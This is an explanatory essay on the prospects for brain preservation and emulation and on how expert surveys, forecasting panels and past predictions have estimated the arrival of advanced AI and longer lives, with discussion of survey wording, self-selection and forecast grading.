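A person who dies before emulation is possible could be emulated later only if their brain kept its structure for decades or centuries. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy published in 2015, is designed to do this. Technicians pump glutaraldehyde, a chemical fixative, through the blood vessels to link proteins together and stop decay. They then add antifreeze gradually and cool the brain to about −135 °C, where its water becomes a glass instead of forming ice crystals that would tear the tissue.

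McIntyre and Fahy tested the method on rabbit and pig brains. Electron microscope images taken after rewarming showed well-preserved cells and synapses. The method makes ordinary revival practically impossible, because no known treatment undoes the fixation. It suits people who hope someone will one day scan their brain. Traditional cryonics omits the fixative in the hope of biological revival, but the antifreeze draws water out of the brain and shrinks it, which makes the fine structure harder to examine.

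Memory has survived cooling in one animal experiment. Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco trained worms to respond to a smell, cooled them to a glassy state without aldehyde, and found that they still remembered after being revived. But the worms were only one millimetre long, so antifreeze could reach all of their tissue quickly, and the researchers tested memory in the living worms rather than recovering it from a scan.

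To recover a memory from a fixed brain, someone would have to find it in the tissue. Long-term memories probably depend on lasting structure, since patients keep theirs after operations in which surgeons cool the body and the brain's electrical activity stops. But the structures visible under a microscope may not contain all the information. Some of it might lie in the states of individual proteins, which fixation could alter and current images do not show. Neuroscientists disagree widely about how likely the method is to preserve the information that memories depend on.

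A direct test would be to train some mice on one task and others on a second, preserve all the brains, and ask researchers who don't know how each mouse was trained to sort the brains by task from scans alone. Success would show only that one simple difference is readable, but that would be far better evidence than more pictures of intact synapses.

The animal results also come from nearly ideal conditions, because the technicians could start as soon as circulation stopped, or before. People often die hours away from anyone who could preserve them. During the delay, cells begin to break down, and clots can keep the fixative out of parts of the brain. Good preservation in a pig is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on a person found the morning after death.

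### Would the original person survive?

If every step worked and the emulation had all of someone's memories and habits, it would believe it was that person. A copy made while the original was still alive would believe the same thing. The original and the copy could then lead separate lives, so they could not both be the person who existed before the copying. It is hard to see why destroying the original at the moment of copying would change whether the copy is that person.

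Some philosophers hold that continuity of memory and character is what matters in survival, and that a good enough copy would provide it. Others think a person is a living body, so the copy would be someone new. Chalmers has suggested that replacing the brain one neuron at a time would be more likely to preserve the person than scanning and destroying the brain. No experiment can decide between these views, because the emulation would give the same answers to every question whichever view was true. Someone who chose preservation would be relying on a view of identity as well as on the technology.

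### Could AI shorten the wait?

AI has already made tracing neurons much faster. Reconstructing a neuron from the first images of a whole fly brain took about 11 hours of human work, while a later project that used automated tracing needed about 19 minutes of checking per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that manual checking has accounted for more than 95 per cent of the cost of electron microscope maps of mouse tissue, and that the newest methods reduce important errors at least tenfold. If checking made up 95 per cent of the $8.6 trillion estimate for a human brain and became free, the cost would fall to $430 billion. AI might also find rules linking structure to activity that people have missed, and could choose which neurons to stimulate next to test those rules.

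The remaining steps mostly involve handling tissue. People or robots must fix the brain, cut or expand it, stain it and image it, with enough microscopes to finish in a reasonable time. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that failed to stain an important protein could not go back and do it later. It would want to practise on several mice first, and the McGovern Institute reports estimates that even a complete mouse wiring diagram is 10 to 15 years away. Implants are delayed by the time it takes to observe them in patients. Software updates can improve decoders, but Neuralink's speech trial follows each participant for a year after surgery to measure safety, and faster thinking cannot shorten a ten-year test of an electrode.

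Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report with Zanichelli, guesses that the first human emulation might come in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars if models of small brains succeed first, though he allows for another 20 to 50 years. Large investment and very capable AI could make it happen much sooner, but an AI system that could direct all this work would already be at least as capable as the human researchers it replaced. Chalmers used emulation to argue that human-level AI is possible. On present evidence, AI is likely to reach that level by another route, and human emulation is likely to follow years later, if at all.

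## Surveys of experts and forecasting panels

Schons's date for the first human emulation is one specialist's opinion. A survey can show whether other specialists share such an opinion, but not whether it is correct. Nobody has experience with human-level AI or brain emulation, and rewording a question can change the typical answer by decades.

### When machines might outdo people

The longest-running survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences and journals four times. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents, chosen at random, instead answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point when engineers could build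 machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The last two columns show when the combined forecast reaches a 50 per cent chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21 per cent | 2061 | 2138 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17 per cent | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15 per cent | 2047 | 2116 |
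| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10 per cent | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the last of these surveys only in September 2026, so its answers are almost two years old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the project invited 19,874 authors, received 2,052 answers, and removed those from people it had invited by mistake. The largest change, between 2022 and 2023, followed the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts also widened the survey from two conferences to six publication venues in 2023, which makes those two years harder to compare, but the further drop to 2042 came from a survey of the same six venues.

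To get these dates, AI Impacts asks each person for three points on a probability curve. Half of the respondents name the years by which they think the chance reaches 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The others state the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's points, averages the curves, and finds the year when the average crosses 50 per cent. Grace (2022) reports in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that people who state probabilities for fixed years imply later dates than people who name the years themselves.

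The gap between the last two columns is much harder to defend. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation, and the two dates should be about the same. In 2023 they were 69 years apart. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports 1,714 answers to the task question and 774 to the occupation question, so a few odd answers cannot explain the gap. The task question excludes work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, which may account for part of it. Picturing a whole job may also bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. AI Impacts says the cause is unclear.

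The gap between the answers to the two questions had narrowed to 56 years by the end of 2024, but anyone who quotes 2042 alone still picks the question with the earlier answer. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines both questions and recommends quoting a range, with a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and 80 per cent by 2103.

### Is the argument for an intelligence explosion correct?

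AI Impacts has also asked some respondents to judge an argument close to Good's: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Respondents choose how likely the argument is to be "broadly correct":

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100 per cent) | 12 per cent | 7 per cent | 9 per cent |
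| Likely (61–80 per cent) | 17 per cent | 26 per cent | 20 per cent |
| About even (41–60 per cent) | 22 per cent | 21 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Unlikely (21–40 per cent) | 24 per cent | 26 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Quite unlikely (0–20 per cent) | 25 per cent | 20 per cent | 23 per cent |

The share of researchers who thought the argument for an intelligence explosion had at least an even chance of being correct was 51 per cent in 2016, 54 per cent in 2022 and 53 per cent in 2023. Only 299 people answered the question in 2023, so sampling error alone is nearly six points in either direction. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers' forecast for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence moved 14 years earlier, but their views on whether an intelligence explosion would follow did not change noticeably.

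Respondents who answered "about even" were judging an argument that starts from the condition that AI does nearly all research. They did not have to say whether it ever will, so their answer is not a forecast that an explosion has a 50 per cent chance of happening. Someone who gave the condition a 60 per cent chance and the argument a 50 per cent chance would put the chance of an explosion at 30 per cent. The argument is also only that the loop "could" cause an explosion.

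Answers to two related questions suggest that most respondents expect a slow takeoff. If high-level machine intelligence arrives, the median respondent gives a 20 per cent chance that technological progress will speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within the following two years, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. For machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", the median chances are 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within thirty. These figures were the same in 2022 and 2023. They are much closer to Chalmers's view, which allowed decades for the step to superintelligence, than to Vinge's hard takeoff. The second question also has a lower threshold than superintelligence, because machines that are only vastly cheaper than people count as vastly better.

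### Interviews with AI researchers

Survey answers rarely show why people disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere.

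Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Many still doubted that growth would be explosive. Eleven mentioned computing power as a limit, and 15 distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, often expecting the first to be harder to automate.

Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Company staff said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that the companies have investors to impress, and several interviewees noted that firm believers tend to leave universities for the companies. Academics have incentives too, and one doctoral student said that raising the subject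 risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both groups therefore have reasons for their views besides the evidence, and agreement within each group adds little evidence because its members hear the same arguments and share the same incentives.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. The share of all invited researchers who hold the majority's concern could be anywhere from 11 per cent, if none of the other 157 share it, to 97 per cent, if all of them do. Both extremes are unlikely, but the recruitment probably favoured people who already took the subject seriously. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on phrases such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through personal contacts. They claim no consensus. They used Claude to sort the transcripts into categories, and only one researcher developed the themes. The interviews are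 better evidence of researchers' reasons than of how many hold each view.

### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The paper gives no response rate, though much of the self-selection in a standing panel happens when people join.

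The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and when this will happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance and a median year of 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same overall chance and a median year of 2047.

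The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80 per cent chance that it does gives an overall chance of roughly 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s. This conversion is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The question asks what most panellists will agree on, which gives the institute an outcome it can check. But experts may argue for years about whether a system qualifies as AGI, so a respondent who expects AGI in 2040 and slow recognition might reasonably answer 2045.

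The panel also rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI will matter about as much as electricity, 24 per cent as much as agriculture, and 11 per cent as much as the rise of humans. The top level comes closest to a technological singularity, although an impact that large need not come from an intelligence explosion. Since 11 per cent is an average, a minority with very high estimates could account for much of it. Among the 264 respondents who had also answered in summer 2025, both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations, superforecasters by more.

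Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit scored forecasts, expect much earlier dates. On 26 July 2026 their median date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). The first question requires a system to pass a conversation test, a language test and a maths exam, and to learn a video game. The second adds harder tests and the assembly of a complicated model car. Both sets require much less than outperforming top professionals in every office job.

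| Source and date of answers | What has to happen | Median or 50 per cent date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a set of fairly easy tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April to May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms top professionals in non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
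| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Engineers could automate every occupation | 2098 |

Definitions explain much, but not all, of this range. AI Impacts' question about tasks includes physical work and allows no exceptions for cost, so its milestone is harder to reach than the institute's AGI. Yet its date is eight years earlier than the institute's, and its respondents answered more than a year before the institute's panel. The difference must come from who answered, how the organisations asked the questions, or how they combined the answers.

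Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The poll used a looser definition of AGI, as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22 per cent of respondents said that such a system already exists. About 26 per cent said the same of recursive self-improvement with little human involvement. The poll was small, and Playtech gives no response rate, so these percentages are rough.

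### Emulation and revival

Surveys about transhumanist technologies are rarer and smaller. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory (a 12.1 per cent response rate) and 279 had contributed to a general neuroscience conference (7.3 per cent). The invitations mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have reduced self-selection by people who care about brain preservation.

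Survey respondents considered a case in which scientists had a complete structural map of one animal's brain, such as a scan after aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation might provide, and activity recordings from other members of its species. The median respondent gave a 40 per cent chance that someone could in theory use these to build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. If scientists had also recorded the animal's own brain cells, the median rose to 62 per cent. Both figures assume a successful preservation and a detailed scan, and leave out whether anyone would ever do the work, so they are not estimates of the chance that a person who chooses preservation will wake up in a computer.

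The median estimate of the probability that a preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories was 41 per cent, but few respondents gave a figure near it. Answers clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent, so the median reflects a divided field rather than a shared belief that the odds are slightly worse than even. Memory specialists gave a lower median than other neuroscientists (30 per cent compared with 50 per cent), but there were too few specialists to rule out chance.

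| First emulation | 10 per cent confident | 50 per cent confident | 90 per cent confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Respondents chose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so 2125 is a coarse estimate. It is still more than 70 years later than Schons's guess. The 90 per cent confidence in a human emulation by 2200 is hard to reconcile with the 62 per cent chance that an emulation is possible in theory even with good recordings. Some may have expected a different method. Others may have assumed that the event would happen because they were asked to name a year, although "never" was one of the options.

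The following year, the same team asked 334 American doctors how likely it was that a patient could be revived if preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with brain structure intact down to the synapses. In *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston reports a median estimate of 25 per cent. The doctors sounded less optimistic when asked for words instead of numbers, with 47 per cent calling some form of revival implausible and only 28 per cent calling it plausible.

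The doctors answered through Sermo, an online survey platform, and Zeleznikow-Johnston gives no response rate. He says he wants preservation to work. One of his colleagues runs a company that sells it, and the other works for a non-profit that provides it. The team published its questions and data for critics to check. Doctors know how patients die and how quickly blood clots, but revival would depend on technology that no doctor has used. Their 25 per cent estimate is therefore closer to an educated outsider's guess than to a prognosis.

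### Wording and self-selection

The wording of questions about human extinction can affect the answers. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers for the chance that AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others for the chance that this will happen because people cannot control advanced AI, and the median was 10 per cent. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The same reversal had appeared in 2022, when AI Impacts suggested that it might be noise, or that a specific story might feel more probable than a general one. Its recurrence makes noise less likely and supports the second explanation. Portfolio reports that the median for the general question had risen to 10 per cent by December 2024.

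*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes a far larger effect in a 2023 study by the institute. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered with a percentage, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "one in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. That is a 750,000-fold difference. Percentages may push people towards round numbers that are far too high, while the examples may pull their answers down. Either way, most respondents evidently had no stable probability in mind.

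Who answers a survey can affect the results as much as how the questions are worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event on extinction risk a slightly changed version of the general extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with a median of 5 per cent among the researchers. People who choose to attend such an event are more likely to be worried about extinction.

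AI Impacts reduces this problem by inviting authors whatever their views, but it cannot make them reply. A critic commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the invitation to the 2023 survey. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked for this bias in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Senior researchers were an exception, as authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69 per cent as likely to take part as the average author (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Staff at the leading companies are probably also under-represented in the latest survey, because those companies now publish less.

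Such checks compare groups, not opinions, so they cannot rule out the critic's explanation. If researchers who give the explosion argument at least an even chance were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the 53 per cent of respondents who held that view in 2023 would represent only 36 per cent of the people invited. Even with selection this strong, a large minority of researchers would take the argument seriously, but not a majority.

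### How to read a median

A median year is the point by which an event is as likely as not to have happened. It is not the same as the most likely year, and the event could happen earlier. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2047 and a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027. Someone planning for the earlier date would have had about four years to prepare, compared with 24 for the median.

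A median also hides disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 the institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or higher, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or lower.

Medians are most useful for tracking changes when the same organisation asks similar people the same question. In surveys that meet this condition, AI researchers have come to expect capable machines much sooner than they did in 2016. The newest date may still be inaccurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts' recent forecasts mostly underestimated the pace of progress, and a group that has repeatedly moved its date in one direction may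 have to move it again.

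## How past forecasts have fared

Todd found that experts have recently underestimated AI, but for most of the field's history, the best-known forecasts predicted advances too early. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. Forecasts about longer lives have also been wrong, and some of the most famous predictions are too vague to score.

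### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 257 predictions that two researchers had collected from publications since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong converted each to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. The dates differed widely, often by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. An even spread over the next fifty years would have put only 19 in that range. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

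The study became famous for another result, that experts predicted no differently from anyone else. That result was a mistake. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains, the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model. Kurzweil, Good and three others therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by who had made them:

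| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Other AI researchers | 27 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Futurists | 47 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Others | 13 per cent | 50 per cent |

The groups are small, but they differ. People who worked on AGI expected it soonest, perhaps because people who expect it soon are more likely to choose that work. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* identifies this as one source of bias towards early dates. Another is that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. In the 1970s, Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as had made well-known public predictions by then, and most respondents did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala counted his whole survey as one prediction in their data.

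The clustering of forecasts around twenty years is weaker evidence of error than it seems, even though it looks like a habit. Suppose that in 1950, 1970 and 1990 someone gave AI an even chance of arriving within twenty years. If those odds had been right each time, there would still have been a one in eight chance that AI would not arrive by 2010.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death. This refutes the idea that dates cluster at the end of the predictor's life, but it does not rule out a broader wish to see AI arrive before then.

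### Scoring Kurzweil

In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009, most of them from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 127, or 86 per cent, as entirely or essentially correct. When Armstrong asked volunteers to grade the book's predictions for 2009, they found about as many wrong as right.

The predictions for 2019 did worse. Armstrong split them into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false.

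Much of the gap between Kurzweil's grades for his own predictions and other people's grades comes from his wording. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil*, which covers the 2009 predictions, noted that "X is Y" can mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once. The volunteers disagreed most about a prediction that computing would be everywhere in 2019, so that "a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue". In 2018 the Pew Research Center found that 95 per cent of American teenagers had access to a smartphone and 88 per cent to a desktop or laptop at home. If a phone counts as a computer and "a student" means an American student, the prediction is true. If only a desktop or laptop counts, it is roughly true, since about one in eight teenagers had neither at home. If it covers the whole world, it is false, because about two-thirds of school-age children had no internet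 connection at home in 2020.

On the volunteers' scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), the standard deviation for this prediction was 1.7, about what it would be if a quarter of them had given one extreme answer and the rest the other. Graders can also disagree when a prediction combines several claims. If three out of four parts come true, a strict grader records a failure and a lenient one a near success. One reader who required every part to be true scored Kurzweil at 10 to 20 per cent, compared with over 50 per cent under Armstrong's method.

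Vagueness does not explain the worst failures. The volunteers agreed perfectly on five predictions, and all five were false. These were about virtual reality, including phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room. Two other false predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would be remote, seemed to come true in 2020, but because of a pandemic.

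Kurzweil deserves credit for giving dates and for keeping to one that once looked extreme. He has long predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse as a person would. Forecasters on Metaculus now expect fairly general AI around the same time. But Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, complains that Kurzweil's 2024 book does not satisfactorily explain his earlier failed predictions.

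### What would settle Vinge's window

Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, which leaves about four years. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005. Two of his four routes count people working closely with computers as superhuman, so unless a test is agreed before 2030, people could claim afterwards that the prediction had succeeded. Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test in 1993, so by a loose enough standard his prediction had come true before he made it.

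A fair test of Vinge's forecast would require one AI system to outperform the best human specialists in nearly all intellectual work, including AI research, without human help. Independent judges would need to set long projects on unfamiliar problems, as well as exams. If no system passed by the end of 2030, Vinge would have been wrong about the date.

Vinge described a levelling-off of hardware as a sign that his forecast was failing, but this has not happened. The speed of individual processors stalled around 2005, but manufacturers put more of them on each chip and total computing power kept rising. This removes one reason to expect the forecast to fail, though it is little evidence of whether the rest of it will come true.

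### Bets and dates on longer lives

Austad bet Olshansky that someone alive in 2000 would reach 150 with a sound mind. Each man put $150 into an investment fund and added $150 more in 2016. The winner's heirs will collect in 2150. Because neither man can collect the money himself, the bet does little to punish overconfidence, but its terms are clear enough that their heirs should be able to agree on who won.

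Jeanne Calment, who had the longest life on record, died in 1997 at 122, and nobody since has reached 120. Past 110, people have roughly an even chance of dying each year. If that never changed, someone aged 110 would have about one chance in a trillion of reaching 150. Even if a million people now alive reached 110, the chance that any of them would win the bet for Austad would be about one in a million. The bet therefore depends almost entirely on whether scientists learn to slow or reverse ageing, as both men accept.

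In 2004, de Grey gave a range of 25 to 100 years. In 2011, he instead told Reuters that there was an even chance of bringing ageing under decisive medical control within about 25 years, or by about 2036. In 2021, he gave an even chance of reaching longevity escape velocity by 2036. His central date therefore barely moved in a decade, unlike forecasts that always stay twenty years away. But recent gains in life expectancy are far below the rate needed for escape velocity.

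In his 2024 book, Kurzweil gives an earlier date, predicting in a heading that Sarosiek quotes that "diligent people" will reach longevity escape velocity by around 2030. This is hard to test, because if someone follows the advice and still ages, the failure could be blamed on a lack of diligence.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Since 2022, forecasters have more often been surprised by how fast AI improved. That year the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, both subject experts and superforecasters. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters gave a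 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

The institute's later panel made a similar mistake about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. In a survey run from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

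The experts underestimated the pace of progress, but the size of their error is uncertain because the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, which looks like five years of progress in a few weeks, but the 95 per cent interval around its score of 33 per cent runs from about 15 to 58 per cent. A reader also pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones.

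The same thing happened with time horizons. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task AI would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The median answers from experts, superforecasters and the public were all between 3 and 3.5 hours. The institute notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

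People who expected rapid progress forecast more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from 421 people, most of whom found the survey through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88 per cent | 80.9 per cent |
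| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62 per cent | 82 per cent |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60 per cent | 72.6 per cent |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40 per cent | 40.7 per cent |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2 per cent | 0.6 per cent |

Even this group predicted only half the revenue that the companies earned. It also predicted much more public concern than there was, so forecasters who underestimate how fast AI's abilities or sales will grow do not necessarily underestimate how fast it will affect society.

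The largest recent miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though validating the result could take several years. In November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had also proved the Riemann hypothesis, in a form a computer can check. If either proof stands, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

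Some forecasters instead expected progress too soon. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. He seems to have been only about nine months early. Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 was mostly false. Todd found that company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

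Todd's own forecasts underestimated the pace of progress partly because he could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, but the faster trend continued.

### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the near future in far more detail than a survey can. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over coding and then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, one in which the companies keep racing and one in which they slow down. When they published it, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

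A detailed scenario is easier to check than a vague one but less likely to come true as a whole. If a scenario has ten independent steps and each is 90 per cent likely, the whole scenario has a 35 per cent chance of coming true. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, acknowledges this trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) and argues that specific hypotheses are useful even when they are unlikely.

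*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a good forecasting record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises his 2021 forecast of the following five years as almost entirely right, but it also lists misses. He expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024, but they came in 2022, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected did not appear. The praise comes from Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, so it is not independent.

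In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its AI 2027 scenario by comparing how far each quantity had moved with how far it was predicted to move. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was far behind. The best score was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5.

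| Date of grading | What the authors graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Average across categories | 58 to 66 per cent of the scenario's pace |
| Early 2026 | Average across single predictions | 75 to 84 per cent |
| July 2026 | Overall pace | About 75 per cent |
| August 2026 | Overall pace | 70 to 90 per cent |
| November 2026 | How much AI is speeding up AI progress | Five months ahead of the scenario |

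The first two rows use the same 15 predictions. Seven of them concern computing power, so counting every prediction equally gives that subject almost half the weight. The authors prefer to average by category, which is sensible and gives them the lower grade. The score for time horizons depends on whether progress is compared with their underlying model or with the graph they published, which contained an error. Progress was at 104 per cent of the pace in the model, but only 66 per cent of the pace in the graph.

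The authors also lowered a starting point, because they now think AI was helping research less in early 2025 than they believed at the time. One of them explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that this correction, more than slow growth since then, accounts for the low score on research speed. Outsiders can check much of the arithmetic because the authors published their spreadsheet. But the authors also wrote the predictions, chose which ones to count and judged the qualitative ones, rating most of them as on pace. They admit that at least one of the qualitative predictions was easy, because it was already true when they published it.

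The November result came from new evidence from METR, which had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4 per cent. They now expect AI systems that can replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

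The item furthest from the scenario's pace in the first grading became the strongest evidence for the scenario's dates nine months later, which is a good reason to distrust any single grade. METR would not be surprised by a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the evidence it found most informative is not public.

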